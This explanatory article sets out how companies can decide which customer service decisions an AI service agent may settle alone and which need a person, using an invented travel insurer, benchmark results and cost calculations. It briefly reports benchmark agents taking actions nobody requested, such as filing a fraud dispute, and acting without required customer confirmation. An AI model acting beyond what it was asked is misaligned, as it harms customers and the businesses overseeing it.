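# Deciding which customer service interactions need a person: criteria for planned human intervention points

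## Why a difficult request is not the same as one that needs a person

An AI service agent is a language model that answers customers' questions and can look up records or take actions through a company's systems, such as changing bookings, paying refunds and closing accounts. Companies that use one must decide which requests it may settle alone and which need a person. Difficulty is a poor basis for that decision, although the usual rule of thumb is to give software the easy requests and people the hard ones. Some long requests have one correct answer that a program can work out, while some that are only a line long call for judgment or care.

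### How an AI service agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, instructions and tools. The model reads the conversation and chooses the next step. The instructions are the company's written policy, such as which fares it refunds and what proof of identity it requires. The tools are software functions the model can call. Some only fetch information, such as a customer's order history. Others take action by updating a record, sending an email or passing a ticket to a staff member.

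Many companies add a library of documents that the agent searches as it works. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 such documents, covering its products and internal procedures. Many of the bank's tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right one cannot make the requested change.

A customer writes that she has moved house. The agent's instructions require an identity check, so it asks for her date of birth and calls a tool that fetches her record. If the details match, it asks for the new address, calls a second tool that overwrites the old one, and confirms the change. Software enforces some limits on what the agent may do, while others exist only as text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline with both kinds of limit. A tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that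 is missing from the customer's profile. But the airline's baggage allowance exists only in the written policy, so the agent itself has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

The risk rises as an assistant's tools let it do more. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes Furnished Finder, a rental-listings company whose assistant starts with basic questions. The company is now considering letting it view accounts and, after that, change them.

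### Support tiers and what they sort by

Support departments sorted requests into tiers long before language models existed. First-tier staff record each problem and solve the common ones, often from a script. They pass the rest to more experienced second-tier technicians, who pass what they cannot solve to third-tier specialists, sometimes the people who built the product. This saves money because more experienced staff cost more and most requests do not need them.

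Older practice recognised that difficulty is only one reason to pass a case on. EGI's *Escalation*, a glossary entry from a federation of research computing centres, distinguishes functional escalation, which moves a case to someone with other skills or access rights, from hierarchical escalation, which moves it to someone with more authority. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* makes the same distinction and links hierarchical escalation to serious incidents that management must at least know about. A junior clerk may know exactly what refund would be fair but lack the authority to grant it, and sending the case to a more skilled technician would not help.

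Some current advice about AI no longer separates difficult requests from those that need a person. *Not Every Interaction Is Created Equal* (McMullan, 2025), written for the contact-centre software vendor Observe.AI, applies the three tiers to AI agents. The first two tiers differ mainly in difficulty, with one-step questions in the first and requests that involve several systems and business rules in the second. The third covers high stakes, strong emotion, exceptions to policy, complaints and legal issues, but these requests aren't necessarily hard to carry out. A one-step request from a customer in tears therefore fits both the first tier and the third. ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?* quotes similar advice from Laura Bishop of the British Standards Institution, who would use AI where customers benefit from quick, consistent support and people for the "more complex" interactions.

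Tiers suited human staff because longer procedures took more of someone's time and additional rulebooks required more training. These limits matter less for software, and AI agents now complete long service procedures on benchmarks, though unevenly. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls, but each task has one correct final state of the bank's database. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. A new employee might think this calls for judgment, but anyone who had read enough of the rules would know to cancel the card.

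### Complexity and the grounds for involving a person

Complexity is the number of steps, systems, rules and facts needed to reach an answer. A complex procedure calls for hard testing before a software agent is trusted with it, since a procedure with thirty steps can go wrong in thirty places. If the agent fails the tests, staff should keep the work, but only until the software improves. Unclear intent, a need for discretion, high stakes and distress are different reasons to involve a person, because they can be present even when the procedure is trivial.

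These grounds apply to individual decisions rather than to a whole contact, meaning one customer conversation. A decision is a choice that changes what the customer gets or is told, and a contact may contain several. For example, a customer who writes about a disputed claim may also want a copy of his policy, which the agent can send while the claim waits for a person.

Intent is unclear when the customer's words fit two or more outcomes and the agent cannot tell which one the customer wants. Yao and colleagues faced this problem when writing their test tasks. If the instructions for a simulated customer did not name a payment method, the customer might pick a different one on each run and leave a different result in the database. The team ran each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times and revised the instructions until they were confident that only one outcome was possible, a step that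 real customers' requests do not go through.

Discretion is the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, or to make an exception to the rules. People disagree about whether software should have any. OpenAI recommends agents for work that involves "nuanced judgment", such as refund approval, arguing that rule-based systems handle such cases poorly. In the same guide, it advises human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. Even with a more capable and reliable agent, a company still has to decide who may grant exceptions in its name.

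The stakes of a decision are how much harm it would do if wrong and how reversible that harm would be. An insurer's refusal to authorise an ambulance flight has higher stakes than a misspelt address, because the insurer can correct the address in a minute but cannot undo the refusal once the patient has gone without the flight.

Distress is present when a customer is grieving, frightened or angry enough that the manner of the response matters as well as its content.

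A request may also need a person because the law requires one to take part in the decision, because the law entitles the customer to one, or because the customer asks for one. Any of these can apply to a request that the software could otherwise settle easily.

A written service policy often already identifies some of the requests that need a person. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark that takes its policy text from published service guidelines, groups 132 cases by what the policy requires. In 71 of them the agent must approve or refuse by rule, in 34 it must escalate, and in 10 it must first verify the customer's identity. The other 17 center on a customer who misremembers a fact or keeps pushing. Length does not affect the grouping. The researchers wrote the deciding facts by hand, so the proportions don't show how often each kind of case occurs in real traffic.

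### Four cases at an invented travel insurer

In an invented example, a travel insurer receives 40,000 contacts a month. Its AI service agent closes 30,000 of them, and staff deal with the other 10,000. Four customers write on the same morning.

The first has moved and wants the insurer to change her address.

The second customer is cancelling a journey of three linked bookings, each with its own cover, and wants his premiums back. The invented insurer refunds the whole premium within 14 days of purchase. After that, it refunds half if the booking starts more than 30 days from now, and otherwise nothing. He bought cover for the flight (£30) and the cruise (£60) in the spring, and cover for the hotel (£45) last week. The flight leaves in 28 days and the cruise in 33. The agent has to fetch three records, compare six dates, check that he has made no claim on any of the policies and issue one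 payment. He is owed nothing for the flight, £30 for the cruise and £45 for the hotel, a total of £75, and every competent clerk would reach the same figure.

The third customer writes that her husband has died and that she needs to cancel his policy. The agent has tools to cancel the policy and refund the unused premium, and doing both takes less work than the refund for the three bookings.

The fourth came home by air ambulance from a mountain region and has a bill for £48,000. His policy pays for evacuation when it is medically necessary. The doctor who treated him says it was, but the insurer's medical adviser believes a local hospital would have been enough. The file holds both opinions, several invoices and the policy wording, which does not define "necessary".

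| | The AI service agent can settle it | It needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Address change: one record, one correct result | Widow cancelling her late husband's policy: distress |
| **Complex** | Refund across three linked bookings: many steps, fixed rules, one correct result | Disputed medical evacuation: discretion, high stakes, probably distress |

If the invented insurer sorted these contacts by difficulty, it would get two of the four wrong. It would send the refund to a staff member, who could only delay it. This is an unneeded handover, a case that goes to a person although the agent could have settled it properly. It would also leave the widow with the software, which is a missed handover, a case that needed a person and did not get one. The second error is also harder to notice, because a manager who counts closed contacts would count the widow's as a success.

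Sorting requests by what the agent can do doesn't help the widow either. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that includes a simulated telephone company, instructs its agent to transfer a customer to a person "if and only if" the request lies beyond the agent's own actions. Under such a rule the widow would never reach a person, because the agent has a cancellation tool. Her placement is the most debatable of the four in the table. Some bereaved people would rather fill in a form than talk to a stranger, and the invented insurer should let them. But it should not leave her without a person to talk to because her request was easy to process.

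The table resembles an older scheme in *Brave new world*, where Wirtz, Patterson and colleagues (2018) set the cognitive complexity of a service against its emotional and social complexity. They expected robots, which for them included chatbots, to take over work with little emotional content, and people to keep the rest, with software support where the analysis was also hard. They proposed the scheme without testing it, before the present generation of language models. It also sorts whole industries and types of service, so it classes insurance as cognitively complex and emotionally simple. That fits the refund but not the widow or the man with the air ambulance bill. The scheme also has no separate axis for discretion or stakes.

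### Four forms of human involvement

A person can take part in a decision in several ways, and they differ in cost and in what the customer notices.

In a handover, the AI service agent transfers a live contact to a staff member, who talks with the customer directly from then on. At an approval gate, the agent prepares an action, such as a payment, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The customer may notice only a wait.

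The agent can also ask a staff member a question and continue the conversation itself. In *Human in the Loop*, documentation from the software vendor ASAPP, the staff member receives the question with a transcript and a summary, and can answer it, ask for more information from the customer or pass the contact to a colleague who takes over live. One person can help with several conversations at once. By default, the customer goes to a live staff member if nobody picks up the question within 60 seconds or responds within 300 seconds. ASAPP also offers a mode in which a person approves every message before the customer receives it.

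The remaining form is later review, in which a staff member reads a contact after it has ended and corrects what went wrong. It comes too late to prevent harm, so it suits decisions that the company can reverse. It also usually covers few contacts. Anshuman Singh, who runs the customer service contractor HGS UK, told ITPro that traditional contact centres audit one to three percent of interactions. At that rate, staff would review 300 to 900 of the 30,000 contacts that the invented insurer's agent closes each month.

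The type of human intervention has to suit the reason for it. An approval gate can stop a wrong payment on the evacuation claim, but it would not help the widow, who would still be writing to a machine. A question to a staff member works well for a small matter of discretion, such as whether to waive a fee, where the customer mostly wants a quick answer. Distress calls for a handover, because only a handover brings a person into the conversation.

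### Intervention points

An intervention point is a place in the workflow, fixed before deployment, where a person must or may take part. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer support agents, represents a company's procedures as a graph. Each node contains a description of the task, the tools available for it and the conditions that lead to the next node. In such a graph, an intervention point is a node or path where a person takes part. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has a support workflow of this kind, with an escalation gate among its steps and a policy gate that rejects unsupported credits and legal promises without changing any business record. Companies fix these points beforehand partly because a model that decides case by case whether to call for help may decide inconsistently from one customer to the next.

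At the invented insurer, the cancellation workflow has an intervention point right after the customer's first message. Its trigger, the condition that starts a handover, is any indication that the policyholder has died. If the system detects this, the agent fetches the policy and passes it, with the customer's message, to a staff member who handles the cancellation. All other cancellations continue to the refund rules.

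## Listing the decisions in customer contacts and finding those that are only complex

The grounds for involving a person apply to decisions, but many companies give each contact a single topic label, such as "billing" or "claims". Someone therefore has to read past contacts and list the decisions in them.

### From contacts to decisions

A random sample will miss most rare cases. If one contact in 1,000 reports a death, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including even one. The invented travel insurer therefore picks 60 contacts at random, 30 that led to a complaint, and 30 that contain words such as "died", "hospital" or "solicitor". It includes contacts closed by its AI service agent, to find missed handovers, and contacts closed by staff, to find unneeded ones. It can use only the 60 random contacts to estimate how common a decision is, and the estimate will be rough.

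Reading the invented insurer's 120 contacts properly would take about 22 hours at the pace of the expert review in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026). In that study, three experts reviewed 496 complete records of AI agents at work. The review took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes a record.

Reviewers split each contact into decisions, which are the points where the company could have chosen differently and changed what the customer got or was told. Suppose a customer's suitcase has not arrived in Lisbon. She has spent £180 on clothes, wants the money back and asks to extend her cover by four days. The insurer has to decide whether the policy covers delayed luggage, how much of the £180 to pay, and whether to extend the cover and at what price. Looking up her policy is a step but not a decision, because it changes nothing for her. A refusal is a decision even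 if no record changes. If the agent tells her the policy doesn't cover clothes, she doesn't get her £180 back.

Reviewers also note when one decision depends on another. In one task in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The bank's policies on these two requests interact, so an agent that handles them in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state.

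Sorting contacts by topic cannot replace listing the decisions in them. At the invented insurer, "billing" covers customers who want a receipt, but also a man who has lost his job and needs more time to pay. If the insurer gives the whole topic to the automated agent, the agent will hold him to the deadline, and if it gives the topic to staff, they will spend their time sending receipts. "Cancellation" also covers both the refund for three bookings and the widow's request. Narrower topics would help somewhat, but the subject can change during a conversation. Shi and colleagues describe customers who mention a medical emergency halfway through a routine request, after which a different internal procedure may apply.

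### A question sheet for two reviewers

Two reviewers then label every decision separately. It helps if one has served customers and the other knows the policy well. Neither sees the other's answers or who handled the contact, since a reviewer who knows that a staff member took a case may assume it needed one. The sheet can be short:

1. What will the customer get, or be told, as a result of this decision?
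2. Could the customer's words mean two or more different outcomes?
3. Which written rule settles the outcome? If none does, or if the customer wants an exception, write "discretion".
4. If the decision is wrong, will the harm be large or hard to undo?
5. Is the customer grieving, frightened or very angry?
6. Does the law require a person or entitle the customer to one, or has the customer asked for one?
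7. Does the decision need a person?
8. How many records, rules and steps did it take?

A reviewer who writes "discretion", or answers yes to question 2, 4, 5 or 6, also answers yes to question 7. That label is provisional, since asking the customer one question may clear up an ambiguous request. Question 8, which doesn't affect the label, is where reviewers record that a case was laborious, so that they are less tempted to count the labour as a reason to involve a person.

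### Measuring agreement

Suppose the invented insurer's 120 contacts contain 200 decisions, and the reviewers answer question 7 as follows.

| | Reviewer B: needs a person | Reviewer B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: needs a person** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Reviewer A: does not** | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of 200 decisions, or 0.90, but some of this agreement could be due to chance. Each reviewer labels a quarter of the decisions "needs a person". If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "needs a person" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the decisions and "does not" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Adding these gives a chance agreement of 0.625.

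Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the reviewers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.275 / 0.375 ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. A kappa of 0.73 is conventionally considered good agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. Correcting for chance matters most when few decisions need a person. Two reviewers who each marked a random 5% of decisions as needing a person would agree on 90.5% of all decisions, but their kappa would be 0.

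A high kappa does not mean that the labels are right, because two people with the same training may make the same mistake. Kappa is also worth calculating for each question on the sheet, because two reviewers may agree that a decision needs a person, one because of the stakes and the other because the customer is upset. These reasons call for different kinds of help.

### What disagreement reveals about the policy

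The 20 decisions on which the reviewers disagree deserve more attention than the kappa value. Suppose eight of them are refunds close to a deadline. The rule for a half refund counts 30 days "from now", but the policy doesn't say whether "now" means the day the customer writes or the day someone deals with the request. One reviewer thought the rule was clear and the other thought it left the outcome open. Neither reviewer was careless, and the insurer can settle all eight cases by adding a sentence saying that "now" means the day the customer writes.

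Reviewers may also disagree because one of them overlooked a fact, in which case they can correct the label. If both understand the rule and still differ over what would be fair, the decision involves discretion, and managers must either write a rule for it or leave the choice to a person.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them knows an unwritten rule. According to *Hyper-τ-bench*, an announcement from Sierra, a company that builds AI service agents, requirements are often scattered across handbooks, spreadsheets and the minds of the best frontline staff. An AI agent can't follow a rule that only a colleague knows. The same problem occurs in test tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated Sierra's benchmark τ-bench into Japanese and checked its tasks. Three of the shop tasks required the agent to refuse to exchange an item for an identical one, although the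 written policy contained no such rule.

### Four tests for a decision that is only complex

Some of the decisions that both reviewers marked "does not need a person" will still be long and intricate. A company can consider giving such a decision to its AI service agent if the agent can obtain every fact that affects the outcome, written rules determine the outcome once those facts are known, a person or another program can check the result, and the company can undo an error cheaply.

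The refund for three linked bookings at the invented insurer shows how the tests work.

The customer only has to say that he wants to cancel all three policies. The agent can read the rest from the insurer's records: the purchase dates, start dates, premiums and any claims. This depends on the records being current. If staff took a week to enter claims that arrived by post, the agent might refund a policy with a claim outstanding, and the decision would fail the test until the insurer fixed the delay.

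The rules then give one amount for each booking and a total of £75. The wording "from now" also affects the refund. The cruise is 33 days away, so if a staff member picked up the request three days later and counted from that day, the cruise would be exactly 30 days away and the customer would lose his £30 refund for it.

A short conventional program can easily check the result by recomputing the £75 from the same records and blocking the payment if the figures differ. Asking the language model to check its own work would be a weaker safeguard, because it might misread the rule the same way twice.

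A wrong payment is also cheap to undo. The three premiums total £135, so the agent can overpay by at most £60, and the insurer can correct an underpayment with a second transfer. Wrongly cancelling a policy is more serious, because a customer who still intends to travel might fall ill without insurance. The agent should therefore list the three policies and ask the customer to confirm before it acts. The insurer should also promise to restore any policy it cancels by mistake, with no gap in cover. Without that promise, only the payment would pass the test.

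Companies can often fix whatever made a decision fail by connecting a missing database, writing a missing rule, or requiring approval before an action that is hard to reverse. The decision about the disputed air ambulance bill is harder to fix because any definition of "necessary" would leave some medical cases open to argument.

### The tau-bench family

A decision that passes all four tests is suitable for software, but a particular AI agent may still get it wrong. To measure how often agents succeed, researchers have them serve simulated customers. The best-known benchmarks that do this are τ-bench and its successors from Sierra.

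A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent under test cannot see. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change to the shop's database and its messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

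This scoring is quick and allows for different conversations, but it can miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after returning the bottle without the customer's confirmation, which the policy forbids. Since each task has only one correct outcome, a high score is evidence that an agent can handle complex decisions, but it does not show how the agent would use discretion.

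Later versions made the agent's work harder. In the telephone company tasks, customers also have tools, and the agent must guide them through using those tools. In the simulated bank, the agent must also search for the rules. *τ-Voice* (2026) moves the conversation to a phone line with background noise, accents and interruptions.

Scores on the older tasks have risen sharply. In 2024 the leading model, GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In October 2026, Yano and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 84.5% of the shop tasks, 90.7% of the airline tasks and 99.4% of the telephone company tasks, all in Japanese. They did not report its English scores. Of the models they tested on the English tasks with corrected scoring, Qwen3.5-397B had the highest shop score, 88.9%, and completed 86.7% of the airline tasks.

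The banking tasks remain much harder. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a set of independent test runs by Artificial Analysis, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, and two other models are within a percentage point. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model in Sierra's own runs completed 25.5%, though the two sets of runs may differ in their settings. Searching for documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score at launch was still only about 40% when Sierra gave the agents the right ones. Some agents also did what the task required and then took an action nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. A company's own tests should therefore check for unwanted actions as well as missing ones.

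Phone calls add another source of failure. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of the bank and voice tests, voice agents completed 26 to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, compared with about 54% for text models that don't reason before answering and 85% for those that do. The main obstacle was the identity check, because an agent that misheard a name or email address could not continue. In May, Barres, who helped develop the benchmarks, reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with the text models that don't reason.

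### Errors in the tests

Many of the test tasks were faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a university leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Sierra has since adopted many corrections from outside auditors, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In one, the customer asked for a flight of three hours or less, but the answer key required one that took 7.5 hours. In others, the customer never said which card to use, so the agent could match the answer key only by luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions.

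The team also found an error in the scoring. When an agent repeatedly returned an empty or malformed response, the software dropped the attempt instead of counting it as a failure. Counting those attempts barely changed the scores of strong models, but it lowered the score of a small one, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7% on the airline tasks.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives simulated customers realistic emotions, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and had to correct 101 before including them. Experts working with Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 496 automatic verdicts across four families of benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, and disagreed with 92 (18.5%). The team offers its own scoring system as a remedy.

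A company that writes its own tests should expect to make such mistakes too. Yano and colleagues ran every airline and shop task three times and examined those that failed at least twice. This is an easy way to find tasks that no agent can pass. It won't find tasks that agents pass by matching a wrong answer key, so someone should also read a sample of the passes.

### What simulated customers leave out

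Simulated customers are usually easier to serve than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most general-purpose language models played the customer, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the easiest model.

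One reason is that simulated customers volunteer too much. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a customer gives her phone number before the agent asks for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent would have asked. Simulated customers are also wordier and more polite. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when annoyed. These participants were acting out a script, so customers with their own money at risk may be even harder to serve.

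Simulated tests can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent built on the older GPT-4o with people in four countries. On shop tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of the gap on those tasks may be chance, since the team classified each task from only five simulated runs.

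The same agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated customers also predicted its performance less accurately for the second group. A company should therefore test its agent with people who write the way its customers do, even if it runs most tests in simulation.

People's judgments of success also differ from results based on answer keys. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. They thought it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33% of those scored as successes. Faulty answer keys probably explain some of the disagreement. But a customer may also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, so customer ratings can't replace a check against the rules.

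### Reliability over repeated attempts

An average score does not show whether an agent can do the same task correctly every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

To estimate pass^k for one task, testers run it n times and count the successes, c:

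pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 36/45, or 0.80.

Suppose the invented insurer tests two agents on 100 refund cases and both average 90%. The first always succeeds on 90 of the cases and always fails on the other ten, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second has a 90% chance of success on every case, so its pass^8 is 43%. The insurer can find the ten cases the first agent always fails and send them to staff. The second agent could fail on any case, so the insurer would have to check every refund or accept that one in ten will be wrong. This makes pass^8 more useful than the average for deciding what an agent may settle alone.

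Real agents fall between these two. In May 2026 the leading model in Sierra's bank tests, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 37.4% of first attempts, and its pass^4 was 20.6%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^4 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks reliably.

A consistent agent is of little use if it rarely succeeds. The least accurate of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the original airline tasks, at 21.3%, has the highest score for consistent outcomes, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time, which does not raise a pass^k score.

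The 43% figure also shows why short trials are unreliable. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong still has a 43% chance of completing eight test runs without an error. The invented insurer would need 29 runs to bring the chance of an error-free trial below 5%.

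## Unclear intent: asking the customer or handing over

A decision can pass all four tests for software and still go wrong because the agent misunderstood the request. Suppose a customer writes to the invented travel insurer, "I need to cancel my trip." She may want to end her policy and get the premium back, or to claim the cost of a holiday she can no longer take. Written rules cover both requests, but if the agent picks the wrong one, it may refund a £45 premium and end the policy that would have paid her £2,000.

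When a customer's request is unclear, the agent can act on its best guess, ask the customer what they mean, or hand them over to a staff member. The right choice depends partly on why the request is unclear.

### Five kinds of unclear request

The messages in this table are invented.

| What is unclear | Message to the invented insurer | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | "Please extend my cover." | The customer's records, or a question about the new return date |
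| Two requests are plausible | "I need to cancel my trip." | A question that names both |
| The request conflicts with the customer's evident aim | "Cancel my policy. I'm too ill to fly and I need the money for my holiday back." | An explanation of the conflict; a person if someone may be deceiving the customer |
| The customer doesn't know what he wants | "What cover do I need for trekking?" | A few concrete options; a person if he still can't choose |
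| It is unclear who is asking, or with what authority | "I'm writing for my father. Please pay his refund into my account." | Proof of identity and authority; a person if software can't check it |

Missing details are the easiest to deal with, because the customer usually knows the answer. The agent should check its records before asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its questioning model to ask only one concise question at a time, never repeat a question, and never ask about anything the agent's tools can retrieve. When two requests are plausible, the question should name both. "Do you want to end your cover, or claim for a trip you can't take?" is easier to answer than "Could you clarify?"

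When a clearly worded request conflicts with the customer's aim, asking "Are you sure you want to cancel?" will probably get a yes. The agent has to explain that the customer could lose the claim by cancelling. This may not be enough if someone is deceiving the customer. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* describes an assistant that questions customers before they make a payment. If a customer plans to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, it asks how they met, how long they have been together and why the partner can't pay. If the answers match a known fraud pattern, it recommends talking to the bank's support team. The answers can show that the customer needs a person, but they aren't conclusive, because a deceived customer may answer sincerely.

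Customers who don't know what they want may not be able to answer an open question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had rewritten after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the last version added information. Of these 176, 45% had originally lacked limits such as a time or place, and 37% had lacked the right technical term. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know that altitude affects his insurance cover won't mention it. Asking him "Will you go above 3,000 metres?" is more useful than asking "What kind of cover would you like?"

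Doubt about who is asking has to be settled with evidence, because an impostor would also claim to be the customer. Even the correct password may not show that the customer is present. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026), US banks are blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts, including tools that customers have given their login details. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that a group of banks wants to discuss requiring disclosure when a transaction involves an AI agent. The invented insurer pays refunds only to the account that paid the premium, and a staff member reviews any request to use a different one.

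### The expected cost of acting, asking and handing over

Suppose the insurer's agent assumes that customers who write "I need to cancel my trip" want to end their policies, and it is wrong 40% of the time. The insurer restores policies it cancels by mistake, but each wrong guess still costs an average of £30 in staff time and compensation, so acting on the guess has an expected cost of 0.4 × £30 = £12. A handover costs £8, and asking the customer costs £1.50, mostly because some customers give up when asked a question.

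If the agent can't ask, it should hand over, because £8 is less than £12. If it can ask, let s be the chance that the answer settles the matter. When it does, the agent acts correctly at no further cost. When it doesn't, the agent hands over and the insurer pays the £8 after all:

expected cost of asking = £1.50 + (1 − s) × £8

This is below £8 when s exceeds 1.50/8, or about 19%. Even a question that fails three times out of four is worth asking, because it costs much less than a handover.

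More generally, a question is worth asking only if s, the chance that it settles the matter, exceeds the cost of the question divided by the cost of the cheaper alternative. If the guess were wrong only 10% of the time, acting on it would cost £3 on average, so a £1.50 question would need more than a 50% chance of settling the matter. If the guess were wrong less than 5% of the time, acting on it would cost less than the question.

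An answer can also help even if it leaves some doubt about what the customer wants. If it reduced the chance of a wrong guess from 40% to 20%, acting would then cost £6. Adding £1.50 for the question would bring the total to £7.50, slightly less than a handover.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a similar calculation, based on work by Ronald Howard in the 1960s. The agent lists several things the user might mean and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions,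 and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It could only ask or act, so a service agent would also need to weigh the burden of a handover. The team hasn't yet tested it with real users.

Their agent also asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. If a customer asks for "my documents" and the agent sends the wrong one, she can say so. If each correction costs the insurer £2, a guess that is wrong 40% of the time costs £0.80 on average, and the agent should send the more likely document without asking. This reasoning doesn't apply to cancelling a policy, because the customer may not notice the mistake until she needs the cover.

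The result depends on how accurate the cost estimates are. If the insurer's £30 leaves out what the customer loses when the agent guesses wrong, the agent will guess too often.

### When to stop asking

The same rule applies after each failed question. The agent should ask another only if it has more than a 19% chance of settling the matter. The chance usually falls with each question, because the customers who could easily explain themselves have already done so. If it is 60% for the first question, 30% for the second and 10% for the third, the insurer should allow two questions.

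| Questions allowed before a handover | Expected cost per contact |
|---|---|
| 0 | £8.00 |
| 1 | £4.70 |
| 2 | £4.34 |
| 3 | £4.54 |

The limit would be lower if customers lost patience. If the second question cost £3, it would need a 37.5% chance of success to be worth asking, and the insurer should stop after one. The insurer can estimate these chances by counting in its own records how often a first, second or third question made the request clear. It can also test its agent with simulated customers who vary in patience and vagueness, as the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) does.

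Research on software development also suggests that extra questions help little. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents could question a simulated user before starting work. Their results often levelled off or got worse as they asked more, partly because irrelevant answers distracted them. A model trained to ask about what mattered performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

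Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, treat each request as a series of attempts. After each attempt, a staff member either continues or transfers the customer to an expert. In their model, the best choice depends on how many attempts have failed and how busy the service is. The customers they surveyed strongly disliked being transferred to someone who knew nothing about their case, and preferred a transfer with an introduction even if it meant a longer wait. The insurer's agent should therefore pass on its questions and the customer's answers, so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again.

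### Whether language models ask or assume

None of this helps if the agent doesn't notice that a request is unclear, or notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant documents made them ask even less, which is a concern for service agents that search company documents.

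Newer models also tend to make assumptions instead of asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, and made the goal, the context or the limits on permitted actions ambiguous or left them out. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and manages its use of tools). When information was unclear or missing, agents asked for it in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model, so a company may be able to get its agent to ask more often by changing the harness instead of the model.

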